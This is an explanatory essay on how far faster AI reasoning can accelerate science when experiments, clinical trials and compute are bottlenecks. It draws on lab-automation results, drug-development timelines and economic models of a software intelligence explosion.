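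Another neural network turned the measurements into an equation that only describes them. Nobody yet knows why two negative values work as well as two positive ones, since a negative lens normally spreads light out. Light trapped inside the chip may be escaping in a useful direction, but Desai and colleagues say they need further modelling to find out. Prasad Iyer, one of the physicists, told Optics and Photonics News that he would not have tried such patterns because they went against his understanding of optics.

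### Where did the speed come from?

A laboratory can make progress faster by running more experiments, choosing them better or starting with better ideas. The number of experiments is the easiest to measure:

| Project | Trials | Time | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 300 patterns | 5 hours | One a minute |
| PoLARIS | 120 recipes | 12 hours | One every six minutes |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | More than 36,000 mixtures | 6 months | About 200 a day |
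| A-Lab | 353 recipes | 17 days | About 21 a day |

Sandia's trials were quick because the software only had to put a new laser pattern on the same chip, and the robots did not have to handle anything. Ginkgo's mixtures usually needed 20 hours to make their protein, but the incubator could hold hundreds at once.

With enough trials, even random guessing can do well. If n random recipes come from a large set, the chance that at least one is among the best fraction f is

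1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Testing 300 mixtures chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding one of the best 1%, and testing 30,000 gives a 95% chance of finding one of the best 0.01%. The team didn't use the same equipment to test a similar number of mixtures chosen at random, by human experts or by an ordinary statistical program, so the results don't show how much GPT-5's choices mattered.

GPT-5 probably did learn from the measurements, though a simpler program might have learned as much. It designed 7,502 mixtures for the first round without having seen any results, then used those results to design 1,656 for the second. Some of the second-round mixtures were cheaper than any in the first. The number of attempts can't easily explain this, since the second round had fewer than a quarter as many, and people had not yet changed the DNA or the lysate, so those changes can't explain it either.

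Sandia's team did compare its software with trying every option. In a test where only the spacing of a sawtooth pattern could vary, the software found the best spacing with about a tenth as many experiments. That is a real saving, but trying every option is a weak baseline when only one number can change. The 2.2-fold gain over the older patterns does not measure how well the software chose experiments either, because much of it may have come from allowing curved patterns, which the earlier work had not done.

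King's group made a better comparison for the older robot scientist Adam, testing its method against both random choice and always picking the cheapest experiment. The saving was far larger against random choice, so a report that gives only that comparison can greatly overstate how well a laboratory chooses its experiments.

Most of the A-Lab's successes came from published knowledge. Recipes from the models trained on the literature produced 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds. The program that learned from failures improved the results for nine targets, six of which had not formed at all with the first recipes. It also recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted, so that it could skip recipes that would fail in the same way. This removed up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets.

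One bad assumption wasted most of the 384 trials of the October reaction. Nearly all of them contained the same incompatible pair of ingredients, so they gave little more information than a few trials would have. Eight trials with different combinations of ingredients might have revealed the problem sooner. A closed loop helps only if the first batch is varied enough to show what went wrong.

Ginkgo and OpenAI also tried screening GPT-5's plans before running them. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each plan, and the laboratory favoured those with high scores. In the next two rounds, the laboratory chose at random among GPT-5's valid plans, and the cost of the protein continued to fall. Some of the best mixtures had come from plans with low scores.

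## How much can better reasoning speed up science when experiments are slow?

Suppose a chemistry project takes ten months, with six months of reading, planning and analysis and four months of waiting for reactions and measurements. An AI system then does the thinking 100 times faster. The six months shrink to about two days, but the four months of waiting remain, so the project goes only about 2.5 times faster. If thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

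speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

With p = 0.6, even instant thinking could not raise the speed-up above 2.5.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same calculation for a shopping trip in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. They think research is less constrained than shopping, because better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments and the time each one takes. Most of the dispute over how fast AI systems could advance science is about how large those reductions would be.

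### The stages of a drug programme

The durations below are rough. They come from *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) by Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology.

| Stage | Duration | What can happen at the same time |
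|---|---|---|
| Make the compound | Days to weeks | Chemists can make many compounds |
| Test it on cells | Days to weeks | Robots can test many compounds and doses |
| Test whether it is toxic, often in animals | Weeks to months | Laboratories can test several compounds and species |
| Test it on people | Years | Hospitals can treat thousands of patients |
| Watch for long-term effects | Decades | Doctors can already prescribe the drug |

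The stages of drug testing mostly have to happen in order. Researchers need toxicity results before they give a compound to people, and they use early trials to set the dose for later ones.

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years: three of thinking, half a year of making compounds and testing them on cells, half a year of toxicity tests and six years of trials. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the programme still takes about seven years, a speed-up of 1.4. If the AI system also finds a drug so good that the trials take one year instead of six, the programme takes about two years, a speed-up of almost five.

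More effective drugs can have shorter trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. By the usual statistical standards, a trial of a drug that raises survival from 50% to 55% needs about 1,560 patients per group. If the drug raises survival to 90%, the trial needs only about 20 per group, and a hospital can recruit them much sooner. But if the trials measure one-year survival, both still have to follow their last patient for a year.

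Moderna designed its COVID vaccine much faster than it could test it. In January 2020, its scientists settled on a design within two days of seeing the virus's genome. The first human trial began in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine nine months later, which was very fast. Amodei thinks about two months should have been enough. But the main trial could not end until enough unvaccinated volunteers had caught COVID, and that happened quickly only because the disease was spreading.

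Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* objects that Amodei, in an interview, conflated how likely a drug is to pass a trial with how quickly people can run the trial. If AI raised the share of drugs that pass from one in ten to one in two, companies would waste far less money, but a successful trial might take as long as before. The article adds that cost can stop a drug from reaching trials at all. Researchers have good laboratory models of osteoporosis, but the large trials it requires deter investors.

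### Picking the right experiment

A better reasoner may also choose experiments that are more likely to work, and Luuk has a simple model of how much this helps. A researcher of skill β chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are useful. With probability β the researcher recognises the best one. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and has a chance r of being lucky. The chance of picking a useful hypothesis is therefore

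β + (1 − β)r.

If 10% of the hypotheses are useful, a researcher with skill 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time, and a researcher with skill 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The better researcher makes progress 4.8 times as fast. If half the hypotheses are useful, the chances are 95% and 55%, and the better researcher is only 1.7 times as fast. If hardly any are useful, luck hardly helps, and the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine.

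That limit of nine depends entirely on the two skill levels, and nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. Compared with a researcher of skill 0.01, the limit would be 90. But the model also implies a limit that can be found without measuring skill. If one in five of a laboratory's tests now turns up something useful, choosing tests better can make it at most five times as fast, because at best every test would succeed.

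Luuk also ran simulations in which researchers started with little knowledge, faced nine worthless hypotheses for every real one, and could test some ideas only after confirming others. A test took one unit of time in the digital case and 100 in the physical case. If a unit is an hour, the average times to find everything useful were:

| Skill | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 hours | 365 days |
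| 0.9 | 10.5 hours | 41 days |
| 1 (always picks the best) | 9.4 hours | 38 days |
| Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

Skill helped about equally in both cases, but even a perfect chooser needed more than a month in the physical one. (Luuk also made the physical hypotheses depend on one another more, so the time per test does not explain the whole gap.)

In another pair of simulations, better reasoning gave a much larger speed-up when there were many worthless hypotheses. Both simulations started with most of the knowledge already in place. With no worthless hypotheses added, the skilled researcher needed 12 tests and the less skilled one needed 22. With three worthless hypotheses for every real one, the skilled researcher needed 13 tests and the less skilled one needed 98. The speed-up rose from 1.8 to 7.5 times because the worthless hypotheses slowed the less skilled researcher far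 more than the skilled one.

These researchers run one test at a time, which makes skill look more valuable than it would be in an automated laboratory. Suppose both researchers can run ten tests at once, each chosen independently, and 10% of the hypotheses are useful. The less skilled researcher's ten picks include at least one useful hypothesis 88% of the time, so the skilled researcher finds the next one only 1.14 times as fast. Even if useful hypotheses were extremely rare, the skilled researcher would be about 1.5 times as fast, compared with nine times when running one test at a time.

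### Making each test faster or more informative

Luuk assumes that a test takes the same time whoever runs it, and calls this the model's strongest assumption. A clever researcher might invent a quicker test. Luuk replies that checking the new test against the old one also takes time, but grants that later experiments could then go much faster. For example, if a project needs 100 week-long tests in a row, a team that spends 20 weeks developing a one-day test will finish in about 34 weeks, almost three times as fast.

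In the model, a test also reveals only whether one hypothesis is right. Luuk argues that more informative tests would save only a constant factor, which the limit on the speed-up already covers. That seems wrong. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer technician numbers the samples in binary, like the 1,024 variables that needed only 11 experiments, and makes one mixture for each of the ten digits. Each mixture contains a drop of every sample that has a 1 in that position. The ten results give the number of the infected sample. This takes a fiftieth as many tests, even though the technician was no better at guessing which sample was infected.

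Yudkowsky and Soares list combining tests in this way as one way to use more thought and fewer tests. They note that people already do this when tests are expensive. Programmers try things and fix what breaks, but engineers who build a space probe spend a long time getting it right and fit it with as many instruments as they can.

Some items on the list have a mixed record. One is to find the answer in existing observations, which worked for Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention robots that learn in simulators. That worked well for the racing drone Swift, but robots that fold laundry have had to practise on real shirts.

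Another suggestion is to find a faster test that is about as reliable. In the 1990s researchers established that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts how the disease will progress. Drug trials could then measure the virus for some months instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. A similar shortcut failed for heart disease. Heart-attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those heartbeats, which a monitor can confirm within days. A later trial found that more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. Both shortcuts had seemed reasonable, and it took slower studies to find out which one worked.

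Researchers can also run many quick, unreliable tests and average the results. If each measurement has a random error of about 10 units, the average of 100 measurements has an error of about one unit. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the tests share. The cheapest protein recipe from GPT-5 and Ginkgo yielded about ten times as much protein in small tubes as in the robots' plates, a difference that more tests in plates would not have revealed.

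The Human Genome Project is Yudkowsky and Soares' main example of people who keep finding and removing bottlenecks. It finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Better methods and machines let it map most of the genome in the last two years, but those improvements took more than a decade to arrive, and the project as a whole saved 13% of the planned time. It also left about 8% of the genome unread, which scientists filled in only in 2022, with machines that could read longer stretches of DNA.

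Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building new devices to run experiments, such as a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that an AI system would not have to wait for laboratory staff. Somebody would first have to develop the bacterium through ordinary slow experiments. They also say that a civilisation with spaceflight could test general relativity in less than a day with clocks on satellites. That is true, but getting satellites into orbit took decades of building and crashing rockets.

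Finally, engineers can sometimes skip the test and build something that works either way. Relativity predicts that a clock in a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day. Some people involved in the project doubted this, so engineers gave a test satellite launched in 1977 a correction they could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days, saw the clock gain almost exactly the predicted amount, and turned the correction on. A switch with two settings is easy to build, but a doctor who does not know whether a drug helps or harms has no such option.

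### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei predicts that AI systems could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He assumes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies that can direct laboratory work and run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

He lists five things that can hold such a system back:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
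- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose limits, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- The laws of physics do not bend.

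Over time, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slow animal studies.

His estimate of a tenfold speed-up starts from a guess that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, he says biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

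The example is weaker than it sounds. In 1987, Japanese researchers found odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, with no known purpose. Biologists had to sequence many more microbes and viruses before anyone noticed, in 2005, that the pieces between the repeats matched DNA from viruses. An experiment in 2007 showed that these pieces protect bacteria from viruses. A better reasoner might have asked for the sequencing and the experiment much sooner, but would probably still have needed them.

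Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. These views are consistent if experiments cause a fixed delay but many can run at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a lag of a few years between research and results would delay rapid technological progress but not prevent it.

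Suppose every drug takes five years to test, and in 2030 AI systems begin to design ten times as many good ones. The number of new drugs reaching patients each year won't rise until 2035, when it will become ten times as high, provided that hospitals can find enough patients for all the trials. The delay slows progress more when each step depends on the one before. If researchers need the result of one five-year trial to design the next drug, a sequence of four drugs takes 20 years, even if many other sequences run in parallel.

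Some goals, such as longer life, inherently take a long time to confirm. Amodei thinks medicine might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he considers, but he adds in a footnote that people might not know by then whether it had worked.

### Learning from use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* puts transformative economic and social effects decades away. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say this forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. Many of the obstacles are outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

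Narayanan describes one such obstacle in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI. A product has to meet unusual situations in real use before its developers, or the system itself, can learn to handle them. Collecting this experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects when mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan's example is self-driving cars, which took decades. *Lab vs. Life* describes how Waymo's driverless cars crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another, which annoyed the people in the flats next door. Engineers could have simulated this only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

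Medicine has the same problem with rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one such case. Doctors usually find out about these side effects after the drug goes on sale.

The argument is weaker for discoveries that need no public trial. A chemist who reads about a better catalyst can use it next week. But Kapoor and Narayanan have doubts about research too. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) discusses a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists produce more work without making faster progress.

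Narayanan told Cotra that skills carrying over from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. Results from 2026 provide some evidence of the first. GPT-6 Astra has nearly mastered games that come without instructions, but it is much worse at repairing simulated greenhouses. This difference is consistent with Reed's argument about training data, which is similar to Narayanan's.

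### When the experiments run on computers

A typical experiment in AI research is to train a small model in a new way and compare it with one trained in the old way. Such experiments do not have to wait for cells to grow, but computing power, or *compute*, limits them because a company has only so many chips.

AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI systems, which would do the research even faster. If progress keeps accelerating this way without more chips, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. Whether one can happen depends partly on how well thinking can replace compute.

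Economists ask the same kind of question about workers and machines. In a bakery, extra bakers can make up for a shortage of ovens only to some extent. A standard formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here L is the amount of thinking, K is the amount of compute and Y is the pace of research, all set to 1 today. The *substitution parameter* ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Many economists instead use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, limited compute caps the pace of research, however much thinking is added.

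| σ | ρ | Pace with 100 times as much thinking | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | No limit |

The formula for the chemistry project is the case ρ = −1, except that thinking has a weight of 60% instead of 50%. It assumes that thinking and experiment cannot substitute for each other within the project, so the total time is the sum of the times for each task. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses ρ = 0 for research in general, with a weight of 70% on thinking because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. A hundredfold increase in thinking then raises research effort about 25-fold, and further increases would keep raising it without limit.

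The research group Epoch AI has argued that limited compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. It pointed to an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same value applied to thinking and compute in AI research, even unlimited thinking could make the research only about six times as fast.

Tom Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. They come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of thinking to compute by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can often test an idea on a small model, while a manufacturer cannot learn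 much from a tiny washing machine. Researchers can also stop a failing run early and use more efficient algorithms to run more experiments on the same chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has already found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited compute would hardly slow an explosion at first but could stop it later. He defines an explosion as software improving enough in under a year, without new hardware, to have the same effect as 100,000 times as much training compute, and he puts the chance of one at 10% to 40%.

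A commenter on Davidson's post raises the deeper problem that the formula treats its two inputs alike. Suppose AI companies had today's staff but only a man with an abacus to do their computing. Under the formula with ρ = −0.4, replacing him with modern chips could make research only a few times faster, which is absurd. The formula has no term for which input is scarce today, so the ceiling depends heavily on the starting point.

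*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research itself, using data on staff, pay and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies shifted towards it so strongly that the estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other.

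They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models of the day. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even relative to researchers' pay, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments. Buyers do this when they cannot easily replace what has become more expensive, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the formula, but this one is close enough to zero to mean no substitution.

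The same data therefore support both the top and bottom rows of the table. Neither estimate is solid, because there were only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Davidson says that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the number of near-full-size experiments the world's chips could run fell. That suggests researchers can learn a good deal from smaller experiments, which is a reason to doubt the pessimistic estimate.

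Adding more AI researchers may also lead them to interfere with each other's work. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as companies put more agents and compute into a problem, a larger share of the effort is lost to friction and repetition.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for such duplication in a newer model. The model distinguishes between AI systems learning to do more of the tasks in AI research and doing the same tasks with less compute. An intelligence explosion needs both kinds of improvement. If the systems only use less compute, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. The same chips have to cover more work if the systems only learn new tasks.

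Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind, and progress accelerates only if the return is above 1. The estimate is 3.45 for new tasks but 1.07 for efficiency, where the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

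However, this model includes only the compute that runs the automated researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the compute for their experiments, so the 49% does not account for the shortage that Epoch AI and Davidson disagree about. If experiments turn out to be hard to replace, the chance of an explosion is lower.

Very rapid progress in AI research would not speed up biology equally. Amodei expects AI systems to help build better ones, but he thinks this will matter less for other sciences than people might imagine, because by then their pace will depend mostly on things other than intelligence.
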